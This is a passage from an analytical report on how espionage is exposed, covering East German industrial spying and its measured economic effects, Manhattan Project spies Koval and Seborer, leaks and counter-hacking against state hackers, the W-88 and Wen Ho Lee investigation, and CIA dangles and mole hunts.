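A negative *b* means the gap shrank more, or grew less, in industries that the HVA had received more information about. The "other influences" included the initial size of the gap and each country's own research, which the economists measured roughly by patent applications.

They found a negative *b*. In the working paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in the inflow of reports reduced the gap by 6.9 percentage points, measured in logarithms. A fairly small number of high-quality items accounted for most of the reduction. The effect was stronger in industries where East Germany was already closer to the West German level, presumably because engineers there could make better use of what they received.

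The gap could still have narrowed without any stolen documents if the HVA spied hardest for industries that the government was about to modernise anyway. The economists therefore repeated the analysis using only reports from informants who were already active at the start of the period, and again using the changes that occurred when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects. They also tested for an effect on West Germany's productivity gap with other developed countries, which East German spying should not have changed, and found none.

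These checks make the planning explanation less likely but do not rule it out. The HVA may have placed its early informants with long-term industrial plans in mind. The economists also could not find out why informants stopped, and some may have stopped because their industry had become less important to East Germany.

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), the published version of the study, estimates that without industrial espionage the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. This is a percentage of the ratio, so if East German productivity had been 40% of the West German level, for example, it would have been about 35% without the spying.

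The estimate changed a lot between versions. The 2017 paper put West German productivity in 1989 at 189% above East Germany's and estimated that the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. That is a reduction of only about 2% on the measure used in the published article. Another working-paper version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* estimated that the gap would have been 9.5% larger, or about 6% on the same measure if the starting gap was the same. All three versions found that espionage narrowed the gap, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

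The underlying data also require caution. East Germany had no market prices, so a statistician later had to reconstruct the value of its output in euros. SIRA counts items, which could be anything from a trivial note to the plans for a computer. An entry does not by itself prove a theft, since informants could also send home publicly available material.

Macrakis thinks the programme ultimately failed, because it drew resources away from East Germany's own research and because secrecy is bad for science. Glitz and Meyersson call it a success, although they find that industries which received more stolen information applied for fewer patents. The two views are largely compatible, since stolen designs could raise output for a while and still leave the country worse at inventing. Even with the stolen designs, East Germany remained far behind.

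### George Koval's medal

Archives usually open because a state has lost control of them, but a state can also reveal a spy deliberately because it is proud of him. In November 2007 President Vladimir Putin made George Koval a Hero of the Russian Federation, the country's highest honour. Koval had died the year before, and very few people outside Russian intelligence and the FBI had heard of him.

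Koval was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in 1932, and returned in 1940 as a GRU agent. The US Army drafted him and sent him to Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. He later worked at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, that prepared polonium for the bomb's trigger. He left for the Soviet Union in 1948.

The FBI investigated him in the 1950s and questioned people who had known him, but he was already out of reach, and the inquiry stayed secret. The public learned of his spying about half a century later, and only because the Russian government chose to hold a ceremony.

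The FBI had found signs of a leak from Oak Ridge much earlier. In 1944 its agents secretly searched the New York apartment of Arthur Adams, a GRU officer, and found notes on experiments at the site. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, say that the notes could have come from Koval or from Oscar Seborer, another soldier at Oak Ridge, who was almost unknown until their article.

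Intelligence services' proud accounts of their spies are an unreliable guide to who they were. In the early 1990s former KGB officers published memoirs that mentioned an unidentified Soviet spy at Los Alamos with the cover name "Perseus". Some writers spent years looking for him. Klehr and Haynes conclude that Russian intelligence invented Perseus to protect Theodore Hall, a physicist who had spied at Los Alamos and was still alive and unexposed. The Venona telegrams, which the US government released in 1995, identified Hall. He was the third known spy at the laboratory, after Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass. There was also a fourth, who did not resemble Perseus.

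### What the FBI knew about Oscar Seborer

Oscar Seborer studied electrical engineering before joining the army in 1942. He worked at Oak Ridge, then at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946. At the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, he was in a unit that measured ground tremors.

After the war Seborer worked for the US Navy, where officers repeatedly reported him as a security risk because of his links to communists, but none suspected espionage. In July 1951, soon after a court sentenced Julius and Ethel Rosenberg to death, he sailed for Europe with his brother Stuart, Stuart's wife Miriam and her mother. They disappeared the following year.

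The FBI learned why from Jack Childs. He and his brother Morris were trusted members of the American Communist Party who had been informing on it since 1952, in an operation called SOLO. Childs knew Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had worked for Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York. Needleman was trying to find out through Canadian communists what had happened to the missing family, and he revealed the reason very gradually:

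- **November 1954.** Childs heard a Canadian communist ask Needleman how to spell "Seborer".
- **August 1955.** Needleman said that the brothers had fled in 1951 when "trouble started" and were in Moscow.
- **September 1955.** He said that Oscar had been "in New Mexico" and refused to explain further. An FBI microphone in his office confirmed Childs's account of the conversation.
- **November 1955.** He wrote down the family's names, added that Oscar had "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb", and burned the paper.

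The FBI now had solid evidence, about eleven years after Seborer reached Los Alamos, but could do little with it. The Seborers were beyond its reach, and if agents asked too many questions, Needleman might realise that Childs had talked. That would have ended SOLO, the FBI's best source on the Communist Party and its dealings with Moscow. The agents found a partial solution in a letter that Miriam's cousin, worried about the family, had sent to the State Department in 1952. They encouraged her to write again, and Needleman accepted that an anxious relative had caused the inquiries.

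The FBI showed photographs of the brothers to Greenglass and his wife, to the courier Harry Gold and to Elizabeth Bentley. None of them recognised either man. In 1964 the New York office recommended closing the case, but headquarters refused because the allegation was so serious. Miriam came back to the United States in 1969 and told the FBI that she knew nothing about any spying.

### How historians found him

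Protecting Childs explains the secrecy only up to about 1980. Needleman died in 1975 and Jack Childs in 1980, a book revealed SOLO in 1981, and Morris Childs entered witness protection in 1982. The public didn't learn about Seborer for almost four more decades.

The FBI released many of its SOLO files in 2011. The Seborer story took up a few dozen pages among tens of thousands, and Klehr and Haynes published it only in September 2019, in the CIA's journal. Newspapers reported it that November, including The Moscow Times in *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). The disclosure lag was 64 years, and for the last eight of those years the evidence was available to anyone who knew where to look.

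A second source made the identification much stronger. Alexander Vassiliev's notes from KGB files, which became public in 2009, summarise a message from the late 1940s about a group of agents that an Amtorg employee had organised and that included three brothers. One of the brothers, "Godsend", had supplied information from Los Alamos and was now thought to be at university. Moscow wanted to know whether he could go back to the laboratory. Seborer had applied for a job there in May 1947 and withdrawn a month later.

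The notes did not include Godsend's real name, and thousands of former Manhattan Project soldiers were at university in 1947. Needleman's story rested on his word alone, and he was nervous and might have been exaggerating. But the two sources are independent and agree on the brothers, the laboratory and Amtorg, so the match is very convincing.

What Seborer gave away is much less certain. Needleman's "formula" suggests it was something important, but according to the KGB message, the group "had hardly been used for work". Klehr and Haynes suggest that Seborer had worked for the GRU before the KGB took over his group in 1945, which would reconcile the two. After Seborer's funeral in 2015, a Russian acquaintance wrote online that Seborer had received the Order of the Red Star in 1964. Unlike Koval's medal, this one revealed nothing at the time because nobody announced it. Los Alamos National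 Laboratory's *The story of Oscar Seborer* still describes Fuchs as by far the most damaging of the laboratory's wartime spies.

### Files that are missing or still closed

The exposures that followed Venona, Gouzenko's defection and the confessions of 1950 missed at least two spies who had worked on the bomb, Koval and Seborer. Nobody knows how many others there were, if any, because nobody can search the complete records.

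The FBI's released files on the Seborers stop at 1956, and when Klehr and Haynes wrote, the FBI had given no date for releasing the rest. Vassiliev's notes cover KGB files, but Koval worked for the GRU. East Germany's HVA had made statistical sheets on at least 600 foreign agents, but the CIA gave none of these sheets to Germany. Finland's highest administrative court decided in 2009 to keep the country's Rosenholz records secret. An agent whose surname is missing from the cards and whose file was shredded may have left only a cover name and a list of deliveries in SIRA.

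## Leaks and counter-hacking that exposed theft by computer

Hackers who copy files over the internet build up records much as the HVA's officers did. They store the stolen files on servers, write to colleagues, report to customers and send invoices. Mitrokhin spent years taking notes from paper files by hand, but one employee can publish hundreds of digital files in an afternoon. A foreign service can also counter-hack, or break into the thieves' own computers, and read the records without recruiting anyone.

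In most cases exposed by leaks or counter-hacking, the hackers were after emails, call records and government files. Technology was the main target in only two, the theft of F-35 fighter data and a Chinese officer's pursuit of jet-engine designs.

### The Dutch service inside Cozy Bear

In the summer of 2014, hackers from the Dutch intelligence service AIVD broke into a computer network in a university building near Red Square in Moscow. According to de Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*, the network belonged to Cozy Bear, a group that had been attacking governments and companies around the world since 2010. About ten people usually worked there. The Dutch could follow what they did on their computers and also hacked the security camera outside their room. The AIVD compared pictures of everyone who went in to photographs of known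 Russian spies and concluded that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, ran the group.

That November the Dutch saw Cozy Bear preparing to attack the US State Department. The group already had several officials' login details and soon got into the department's unclassified network. The Dutch told the NSA's liaison officer in The Hague. For the next 24 hours American defenders kept cutting the Russians off from their malicious software, while the Dutch told the defenders which servers the Russians were using. The defenders eventually won, but the Russians had already used their access to send a convincing email to someone in the White House, who typed a password into a fake website. The Russians then read White House emails, which the Dutch also reported.

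The Americans learned of the State Department attack within days at most, by far the shortest exposure lag of any case so far. But so short a lag was possible only for attacks that began while the Dutch were watching Cozy Bear, which had been active for four years by then.

A fast warning also needs someone to act on it. In 2015 the Dutch watched Cozy Bear break into the computers of the US Democratic Party and alerted the Americans again, but the United States took months to realise what the warning meant.

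The Dutch could see only one group through the camera in Moscow, which led to some confusion when the story came out in January 2018. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that the United States suspected Cozy Bear of leaking the Democrats' emails during the 2016 election. Six months later, US prosecutors charged 12 officers of the GRU, a different service, with stealing and leaking them. Both services had broken into the party's network.

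De Volkskrant relied on six anonymous American and Dutch sources. The AIVD declined to respond, the Dutch interior minister would not discuss the report with the Associated Press and other media, and the Kremlin has always denied involvement. The main claim is still credible because part of it was already public. According to The Independent, American officials had earlier told The Washington Post that a Western ally had hacked the Russians' computers and cameras. The details of the building and the number of people in it depend more on the anonymous sources.

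The access lasted between 1 and 2.5 years. Hackers often change their methods, and even a new firewall can shut an intruder out. The Dutch were angry that American officials had talked about the operation, and became more careful about what they shared.

### Israel's view from inside Kaspersky

Also in 2014, Israeli intelligence broke into the network of Kaspersky, a Russian company whose antivirus software ran on hundreds of millions of computers. Antivirus software inspects a computer's files and can send suspicious ones back to its maker, which would make it well suited to spying. TechCentral.ie's *Israel hacked Kaspersky, catching Russia using the software to hack US* relays an October 2017 New York Times report that the Israelis watched Russian government hackers use Kaspersky's software to search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programmes. The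 Israelis then reportedly gave the NSA screenshots and documents as proof.

The Americans apparently did not know about the searches until the Israelis told them. One of the computers searched belonged to an NSA employee who had taken classified material home, and Russian hackers reportedly stole the material from it. In September 2017 the US government ordered its agencies to remove Kaspersky's software.

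Kaspersky gave a different account, summarised by Fortune (2017). The company accepted that it had obtained an archive of secret source code in 2014, probably the NSA's, but said its chief executive had ordered staff to delete it and that no third party had seen it. It denied that its programs searched for terms such as "top secret". It also said it had found no sign of Russian spies, or any other intruders except the Israelis, in its network. The company suggested that if the Russian government did have the code, someone could have taken it directly through a back door on the American's computer.

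The two sides agree that the code reached Kaspersky but disagree about whether it went any further. The Israeli screenshots might settle this, but they remain secret, and the American officials who described them were anonymous. Kaspersky's failure to find Russian intruders isn't strong evidence that the code stayed there, since a Russian service might have used an insider or a legal right to the company's data. Even if the Israelis were right about the searches, Kaspersky's management might not have known about them.

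### The F-35 data in the Snowden documents

Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret documents in 2013. On 17 January 2015 the German magazine Der Spiegel published some of them about Chinese hacking. EFF's *BYZANTINE HADES* (2015) lists one as NSA research on the targets of Chinese hacking tools.

According to the Washington Free Beacon, one briefing slide titled "Chinese Exfiltrate Sensitive Military Data" indicated that China had taken more than 50 terabytes from American defence and government networks, including secrets of the F-35's radar and engine. The Register's *Snowden doc leak 'confirms' China stole F-35 data* (2015) reports that the data also included engine schematics, heat maps and methods for cooling the exhaust, which would help an enemy detect the aircraft or an engineer design a similar one.

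Snowden's documents came from the victim's side, so they did not help the US government discover anything. The NSA knew about the theft before it made the slide. The documents told the public more, but American newspapers had already reported a large theft of F-35 data in April 2009.

The documents are more interesting for what they revealed about the NSA's methods. Der Spiegel described how the agency tapped foreign intelligence services' networks and took the data those services were stealing from others. The Dutch and the Israelis used the same method. But the total on the slide does not show whether the NSA reached it this way, and some or all of it may have come from investigations on the victims' own networks.

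The size of the F-35 theft is also uncertain. Defense Mirror's *NSA Claims 50 TB F-35 “Secrets” Stolen by Chinese* (2015) wrongly attributed all 50 terabytes to the aircraft, when the total covers many networks. It also called the data classified. The F-35 programme office disputed this, telling Reuters that the documents showed only unclassified data, as The Washington Times (2015) reported. That may well be true, but the theft could still matter, since most of the documents that Soviet collectors had gone after were also unclassified. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation altogether.

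### Xu Yanjun's phone

Xu Yanjun's own records helped convict him. He was a deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service. He looked for experts at foreign aerospace companies, and his contacts invited them to lecture in China and paid their expenses. In 2017 an engineer from GE Aviation, an American jet engine maker, gave one of these lectures in Nanjing and met Xu, who was using a false name.

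The FBI found out about the trip, and the engineer and his employer agreed to co-operate. In early 2018 Xu asked the engineer for design information and a list of the files on his work computer. They arranged to meet in Belgium, where police arrested Xu on 1 April. He became the first Chinese intelligence officer to be extradited to the United States for trial.

Xu had backed up his phone to iCloud, and FBI agents searched the backup with a warrant. They found messages, calendar entries and recordings of conversations, which helped prosecutors show who he worked for and how he approached engineers. In November 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted him of attempted economic espionage and attempted theft of trade secrets, among other charges. He received a 20-year sentence but went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

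Unlike the Venona telegrams or Mitrokhin's notes, the phone data was proof that prosecutors could put before a jury. The FBI and GE already knew about the plan to steal from the company, so the data did not expose it. The FBI got the data without recruiting anyone inside the MSS, but it had to know whose account to search.

### i-Soon's customers and prices

On 16 February 2024 someone posted more than 570 internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai-based hacking company, on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. The files include chat messages, staff lists, price lists, contract books and a register of hacking operations, according to *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), a four-part study by the BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence service.

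The files contained little stolen data apart from some screenshots and the logs of Asian telephone companies. Many of the files instead list how much access i-Soon had gained to each victim and what kinds of data it could see (Krebs on Security, 2024). In this respect they resemble East Germany's SIRA database.

i-Soon's contract books sort its customers into police, state security, the military and other companies. Most were provincial or local police departments and provincial branches of the MSS, according to The Star's *Hackers for sale* (2024). American prosecutors later counted at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, in U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*.

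These bureaus often bought separately, so the system was much less centralised than the Soviet one. A Chinese bureau could order an attack on a particular target, but i-Soon also stole data on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. It sent a sample first and delivered the rest if the customer approved. If not, it looked for something else. The sample of data from one Kazakh telephone company was 820 gigabytes. Customers were not interested in some of what i-Soon offered, such as information about NATO's secretary general.

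i-Soon also sold hacking tools that customers could use themselves. Its products cost between 30,000 and 800,000 yuan (the higher price is about €103,000), as BfV found from the price list. One was software for breaking into Microsoft email accounts. The indictment adds that i-Soon charged the two ministries between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it got into, and more if they wanted it to analyse the contents.

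### i-Soon's victims

BfV analysed 78 entries for targets in more than 20 countries and territories, mostly in Asia. Its percentages work out to 34 entries for government bodies, 19 for telephone and internet companies, and 25 for medicine, education, or science and technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that Dakota Cary, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, counted 14 governments in one spreadsheet, including those of India, Indonesia and Nigeria. The i-Soon leak pointed to dozens of victims at once, which few human sources apart from Vetrov and Mitrokhin have done. The leak is much less useful for judging how much industrial technology Chinese hackers steal, because i-Soon's customers mostly wanted political information and help with policing.

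The files rarely show what the victims knew. i-Soon's data shows access lasting up to two years, which suggests that many victims had not noticed the intruders or had failed to remove them. i-Soon's staff also admitted that they could no longer access some of the data they had taken from agencies in Myanmar and South Korea, but there could be many reasons for that. BfV considers it extremely likely that many successful attacks worldwide remain undetected, because i-Soon was just one medium-sized company and many others probably do similar work. That reasoning is sound, but it can't be used to estimate the number of undetected attacks.

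Sales documents can exaggerate, and the indictment helps correct for this because it includes failures. In 2017 i-Soon sent deceptive emails to more than 100 accounts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, a US military intelligence service, and got nothing. The following year a former employee tried to break into 63 accounts at the Commerce Department and one of its agencies, but failed, partly because the agency required a second form of identification as well as a password.

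The leaked files are almost certainly genuine. Security Management's *Massive Data Leak Reveals Methods and Targets of Chinese Government* reports that two employees confirmed them and that Chinese police began investigating the leak. China's foreign ministry told the news agency AFP that it was "not aware" of the case (Hotham and Teng, 2024). The government then made information about its contracts a state secret, which also suggests that the files are real.

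It is less clear whether the leak led to the US indictment of eight people who worked for i-Soon and two police officers. *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked* (Cimpanu, 2025) credits the leak with the indictment. Prosecutors filed the charges in the year of the leak, and the indictment describes some of the same products as the leaked files. But the FBI could also have been working from evidence on the American victims' networks, so the leak may have helped an investigation that was already under way.

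### Knownsec and CyberPeace

In November 2025 someone posted more than 12,000 internal documents from Knownsec, a Beijing security company that works for the Chinese military and police. The documents were on GitHub only briefly. The newest documents are from 2023, so whoever copied them probably kept them for about two years or held back more recent ones. The copier could have been an angry employee, activists or another state's hackers.

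One spreadsheet lists 80 organisations from which Knownsec collected data. The company allegedly had 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration records, 459 gigabytes of Taiwanese road-planning data and 3 terabytes of call records from LG Uplus, a South Korean mobile operator. Cimpanu thinks much of this data came from unsecured servers, and considers the leak fairly harmless compared with i-Soon's.

DomainTools' *The KnownSec Leak* (2026) gives a much more alarming account. It describes a database that ranks more than 24,000 organisations in 26 regions by importance, from ministries to power companies, and calls Knownsec a central part of China's cyber strategy. Cimpanu's caution seems wiser for now. DomainTools worked from 65 documents, about one in every 185, and an organisation can be listed as a possible target without having been hacked. Product brochures show what a company wanted to sell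 but don't establish how its customers used it.

Files from another contractor, CyberPeace, leaked by accident when malicious software infected a developer's home computer and copied them to a server with no password protection. The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure* describes plans in the files for a system called Expedition Cloud, where hackers can practise on replicas of foreign power and transport networks. Independent experts were confident that the files were authentic. The files do not record any thefts or name the state body that ordered the system.

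The timing of each of these leaks and the company it exposed were a matter of luck. Unlike Vetrov's French contacts, the readers of a leak can't ask for files from the missing years or from other companies.

### Disputes over who did it

Even a copy of a hacker's whole computer may not show who employs him. Around 10 June 2025, two people calling themselves Saber and cyb0rg copied the files of a hacker who was attacking organisations in South Korea and Taiwan. *APT Down* (Saber and cyb0rg, 2025) lists what they found, including signs of access to the South Korean government's internal network, source code from the foreign ministry's email system and passwords from LG Uplus. The most recent entries were three days old and concerned an attempt to trick staff at the military's counterintelligence command into giving up their passwords.

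The command heard about the files on 16 June, and LG Uplus and several government bodies in July, before publication in August. The only replies were anonymous, so it is hard to tell how much South Korea already knew. Saber and cyb0rg thought the hacker belonged to Kimsuky, a North Korean state group. Others suspected that he was Chinese, and The Diplomat (2025) describes an intense debate about his identity. The victims could change their passwords without knowing who he was, but their government could hardly protest to Pyongyang or Beijing until it knew which was responsible.

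Contractors make such disputes more likely. A state can buy hacking from companies instead of doing it from its own offices, and BfV thinks this makes individual attacks harder to trace to whoever ordered them. On 8 October 2026 the FBI and agencies from six other countries described attacks by people connected with Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese security company. The Hacker News' *FBI Says China-Linked Hackers Ran Portal Giving Third Parties Access* (2026) reports that the agencies used evidence the FBI had recovered in several investigations. The hackers had stolen email from governments, police and hospitals in Southeast Asia, and ran a web application that let others read it. The agencies did not identify those readers. They also used one label for the company and the hackers it supports, and did not specify which of them had done what.

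Integrity Technology Group told the Shanghai Stock Exchange in 2025 that earlier American accusations had no factual basis. Denials like this are weak evidence, because a guilty company or state would deny the attacks too. But the FBI's evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. The agencies traced the hackers' activity back to at least January 2021, but did not date any single theft or say how many organisations had lost data.

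## From a tip to proof, and who is told

A tip from a defector, a mole or a hacked server only starts an investigation. Officials then have to decide whether to believe it, who it points to, what evidence they could use in court, and whether to warn the organisation that lost the secrets. When the CIA received evidence that China had details of the W-88, the most advanced American nuclear warhead, officials made serious mistakes at nearly every step.

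### The W-88 walk-in

In 1995 a walk-in outside China gave the CIA an official Chinese document marked "Secret". It contained design information on the W-88, a warhead carried on the US Navy's Trident II missiles, and technical information on other American warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a report for Congress last updated in 2006, dates the document to 1988.

China began a series of nuclear tests in 1992, apparently to develop smaller and lighter warheads. Some American officials already suspected that its designers were using leaked American secrets, and the document seemed to confirm their suspicion.

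The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the walk-in. Nobody has convincingly explained why a state would advertise its own theft. A controlled source can still deliver true information. American experts compared the document with the real warhead and found that it contained American design information. But the Chinese service had chosen what to include, so the document was a poor guide to what else China had or how China had got it.

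### What the experts concluded and what the FBI heard

The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the American weapons laboratories, asked a panel of experts to assess the evidence. Some were intelligence analysts, and others had designed and tested dozens of warheads. After four meetings they agreed on nine bullet points, though one member dissented from two. The Attorney General's Review Team, a Justice Department inquiry that reported in 2000, describes what happened next in a chapter called *The Predicate*.

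The panel found that China had obtained a limited amount of classified data, which had helped Chinese designers by showing them what was achievable and which dead ends to avoid. But the panel also thought China might have made its advances independently.

The FBI never received the nine points. Officials from the department's intelligence office briefed the FBI on 31 October 1995. None of the weapons designers attended the briefing or knew about it. Censors have blacked out exactly what the officials said, but the Review Team calls it inaccurate and concludes that the FBI spent years investigating "the wrong crime".

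The FBI did not recognise the mistake until 1999, but it could have done so much sooner. One of its own agents had reported a debate within the panel in August 1995, and a CIA assessment gave it another chance in September 1997.

### Narrowing the search to Wen Ho Lee

The department's investigators looked for people who had worked on the W-88 and had also travelled to China or dealt with Chinese scientists. This could only work where someone had kept records of such travel and contacts. The department had no system for tracking foreign travel by headquarters staff in the relevant period, and the investigators got a similar answer about Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado. Their final report concentrated on Los Alamos, mainly because of how officials had defined the leak, and did not recommend investigating headquarters or Rocky Flats further.

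In May 1996 the report named Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos, and his wife Sylvia as "the most logical suspects". The FBI opened a full investigation two days after receiving the report. But the W-88 information had circulated widely. *The Predicate* points out that the source could just as easily have been among a much larger group of contractors, Defense Department employees and staff at other sites.

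Investigators had reasons to look at Lee. In 1982 he had telephoned a scientist whom the FBI suspected of giving China neutron-bomb secrets, and the FBI had investigated Lee for two years. The Attorney General's Review Team rejected allegations that racial bias had led officials to select the Lees. It thought Lee deserved investigation, but that the FBI should not have neglected everyone else.

### Leaving a suspect in place

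The FBI initially insisted that Lee keep his access to secrets, so that he would not realise he was a suspect. British officers had let Alan Nunn May return to London for a similar reason, but they followed him. The FBI did not keep Lee under surveillance. He could still enter a vault holding 50,000 classified documents and use the computers that contained some of the country's most valuable weapons data. In 1997 he copied some of that data to a tape.

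The FBI could have searched Lee's computer files at any time from 1996 to 1998, and even earlier, because he had no legal expectation of privacy that would have prevented it. The Review Team blames bad legal advice, poor communication and excessive caution for the FBI not searching them. The case was also the lowest foreign intelligence priority of the FBI's Albuquerque office for much of the investigation.

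In the summer of 1997 the FBI asked Justice Department lawyers to seek a surveillance order from the secret court that handles such requests, but the lawyers refused. The Review Team thought they were wrong, because the application as written met the legal standard. But the application repeated the Energy Department's inaccurate account, so nobody who knew the facts could have submitted it.

That August, FBI Director Louis Freeh told the Energy Department to stop letting the investigation influence its decision on Lee's access. The department did nothing until December 1998.

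### From 59 counts to one

News of the suspected W-88 theft broke in early 1999. On 5 March Lee signed a form allowing agents to search his office, and the search eventually led to his prosecution. Two days later agents questioned him again and made threatening references to electrocution.

In December the Justice Department indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, but it never charged him with espionage. The Congressional Research Service notes that the information was not classified when he copied it. Lee spent nine months in jail without bail. In August 2000 the lead FBI agent admitted that some of his earlier testimony against Lee had been wrong. The following month Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him.

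Lee's plea established that he had made copies he should not have made, but it did not connect him to the W-88 leak. His known copying took place in the 1990s, too late to have been the source of a Chinese document from 1988. Lee sued over leaks to the press that had identified him as a suspect, and in 2006 the government and five news organisations paid him more than $1.6 million to settle.

### The dispute over what China took

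In April 1999 American intelligence agencies concluded in a damage assessment that China had obtained classified nuclear weapons information by espionage, and that this had probably accelerated its development of future weapons. A month later a House committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox went further and reported that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the W-88.

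The Cox committee had less time to examine the loss of warhead information than its other subjects. The Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* points out that the committee's staff learned of the W-88 loss only in mid-October 1998, and that the committee heard testimony on such losses at two hearings. The committee compiled a much more extensive record on missile and satellite companies.

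Investigators also changed their minds about where to look. The FBI widened its inquiry in April 1999, but five years after the walk-in it was only beginning to search some of the most likely places properly. By October 2000 it was reportedly concentrating on the Pentagon and its contractors, because intelligence agencies had concluded that China had obtained more secrets about missiles, including their heat shields, than about nuclear weapons. So although it is well established that some classified information reached China, it is much less clear how much came from the laboratories.

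The FBI then had to consider whether China had known about its investigations. It had paid Katrina Leung, a Los Angeles businesswoman, $1.7 million for information about China. Another agent had warned in 1991 about her alleged contacts with Chinese intelligence, but her handler and lover, James Smith, kept using her as an informant. After Leung and Smith were arrested in 2003, the FBI reviewed its Chinese espionage cases, including the W-88 investigation, for damage. A judge dismissed the original charges against Leung in 2005, and she later admitted to a tax offence and to lying to the FBI. No one ever proved that she had betrayed any of the cases under review.

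### Aleksandr Zhomov, the KGB's planted source

Intelligence officers call a false volunteer a "dangle". The KGB used one to protect Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who had sold it the names of more than a dozen Soviet citizens working secretly for the United States. As those agents disappeared in 1985 and 1986, the CIA was bound to suspect a mole, so the KGB wanted to give it another explanation.

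In *Beautiful in Another Context*, Orleans (2025) pieces the operation together from published accounts, some of which conflict. The article first appeared that June in Studies in Intelligence, a CIA journal. The CIA's files on the case are still secret.

In May 1987 Aleksandr Zhomov approached Jack Downing, the CIA's chief in Moscow, on the overnight train to Leningrad. He gave Downing recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife, and a long note offering to spy. Zhomov was a real KGB officer who supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow. He claimed he was frustrated with the Soviet system, his marriage was failing and he wanted to live in America. The CIA gave him the code name GTPROLOGUE.

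Many CIA officers believed the KGB would never use one of its own staff as a dangle, because he might really defect. The belief went back to a 1971 study that had found no such case. Ames had worked in the division that held this belief, so he had probably told the KGB about it.

Zhomov also dictated how they would communicate. On Friday nights Downing was to leave his car unlocked outside a restaurant or cinema, with his briefcase inside. About once a month, on a Friday he chose, Zhomov would pretend to search the briefcase and leave documents in it. Under this arrangement, nobody from the CIA could question him at length.

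His early information was accurate. He warned that the KGB would soon send the CIA a series of false volunteers, and they arrived as he had described. He also gave the CIA a correct list of the agents it had lost, but he blamed the losses on brilliant KGB surveillance and careless CIA work.

The CIA pretended to trust the false volunteers because rejecting them might have exposed Zhomov. Handling them took up most of the Moscow station's time. The CIA also dismissed reports from Sergey Fedorenko, a genuine Russian volunteer, partly because of information from Zhomov.

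The officers in charge had been suspicious from the start. They reasoned that if Zhomov was genuine he would be valuable, and if he was a plant his reports would show what the KGB wanted them to believe. This was sensible, but it did not tell them how to find out which he was. Some managers resisted asking him hard questions for fear of angering him. When officers did ask such questions, he gave vague answers or said he would explain once he was safely in America.

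In November 1989 another KGB officer, Sergey Papushin, defected. He recognised Zhomov from a photograph and said Zhomov was happily married. Even so, the five people at headquarters who knew about the case took informal votes, and about half the time a majority judged Zhomov genuine.

The CIA finally tested him by offering to get him out. It gave him an altered American passport and a plan to travel through Estonia and take a ferry to Helsinki in July 1990, but he never arrived. On the train to Leningrad, a man, possibly Zhomov, passed a note to the wife of Downing's successor complaining that the passport was too dangerous to use. The couple then saw Zhomov working openly with the team following them. CIA managers concluded that the KGB had controlled him all along.

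It is uncertain how much this helped Ames. Orleans finds no evidence that the CIA ever thought Zhomov's story was a more likely explanation than a mole, but the operation may have given Ames more time. CIA investigators began to focus on him in late 1989, and he remained free until 1994.

Accurate information was not enough to prove that Zhomov was genuine. A better test is whether the information harms the other side more than a deception could benefit it. After the early reports, Zhomov gave the CIA nothing that would seriously hurt the KGB. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who spied for Britain and the United States in the early 1960s, passed the test by supplying large quantities of missile documents and the names of Soviet agents abroad. Vetrov's documents exposed most of Line X's officers abroad, which is hard to reconcile with Mitterrand's suspicion that the operation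 was staged.

### The hunt that followed Golitsyn's claims

Treating genuine sources as plants can be just as damaging. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in 1961, first said that the KGB had no mole in the CIA, then said that it had one, known as "Sasha". James Angleton, the head of CIA counterintelligence, believed him. Royden (2011) writes in *A Fixation on Moles* that Angleton became convinced that high-level moles were helping the KGB to plant false agents on the CIA.

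*Of Moles and Molehunters* (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1993), a review of the literature by the retired CIA officer Cleveland Cram, reports that Angleton often let Golitsyn read CIA personnel and operational files to look for suspects. Several officers lost their jobs or saw their careers stall. The CIA took four major cases to the FBI, which found no substantial evidence in any of them. In 1980 Congress passed a law that allowed the CIA to compensate some of the officers.

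Yuri Nosenko, who defected from the KGB in 1964, also said he knew of no mole in the CIA. Because this contradicted Golitsyn, the CIA imprisoned him for three years. His treatment helped a real spy escape. Golitsyn had mixed up two Soviet sources in Germany, a low-level CIA contract agent and an American military officer with access to better intelligence. Nosenko had provided a separate clue pointing to the officer, but Angleton's staff ignored it. Cram thinks investigators would very probably have caught the officer if they had combined Nosenko's clue with Golitsyn's.

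The suspicion spread to allied services. In 1972 the Canadian security service dismissed Leslie James Bennett, a senior civilian employee, without substantial evidence. The government later exonerated him. MI5 investigated its former director general, Roger Hollis. Some accusers thought he was ELLI, the unidentified spy Gouzenko had heard about. Later reviews found no evidence for the accusation.

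A CIA study of what insiders called the "Monster Plot" found that this way of thinking had hindered the search for new sources and cast doubt on existing ones. Officers were sceptical of even information they could confirm if it came from a supposedly tainted source. The study did not measure how many opportunities the CIA had missed, because its author did not have time to search the case files.

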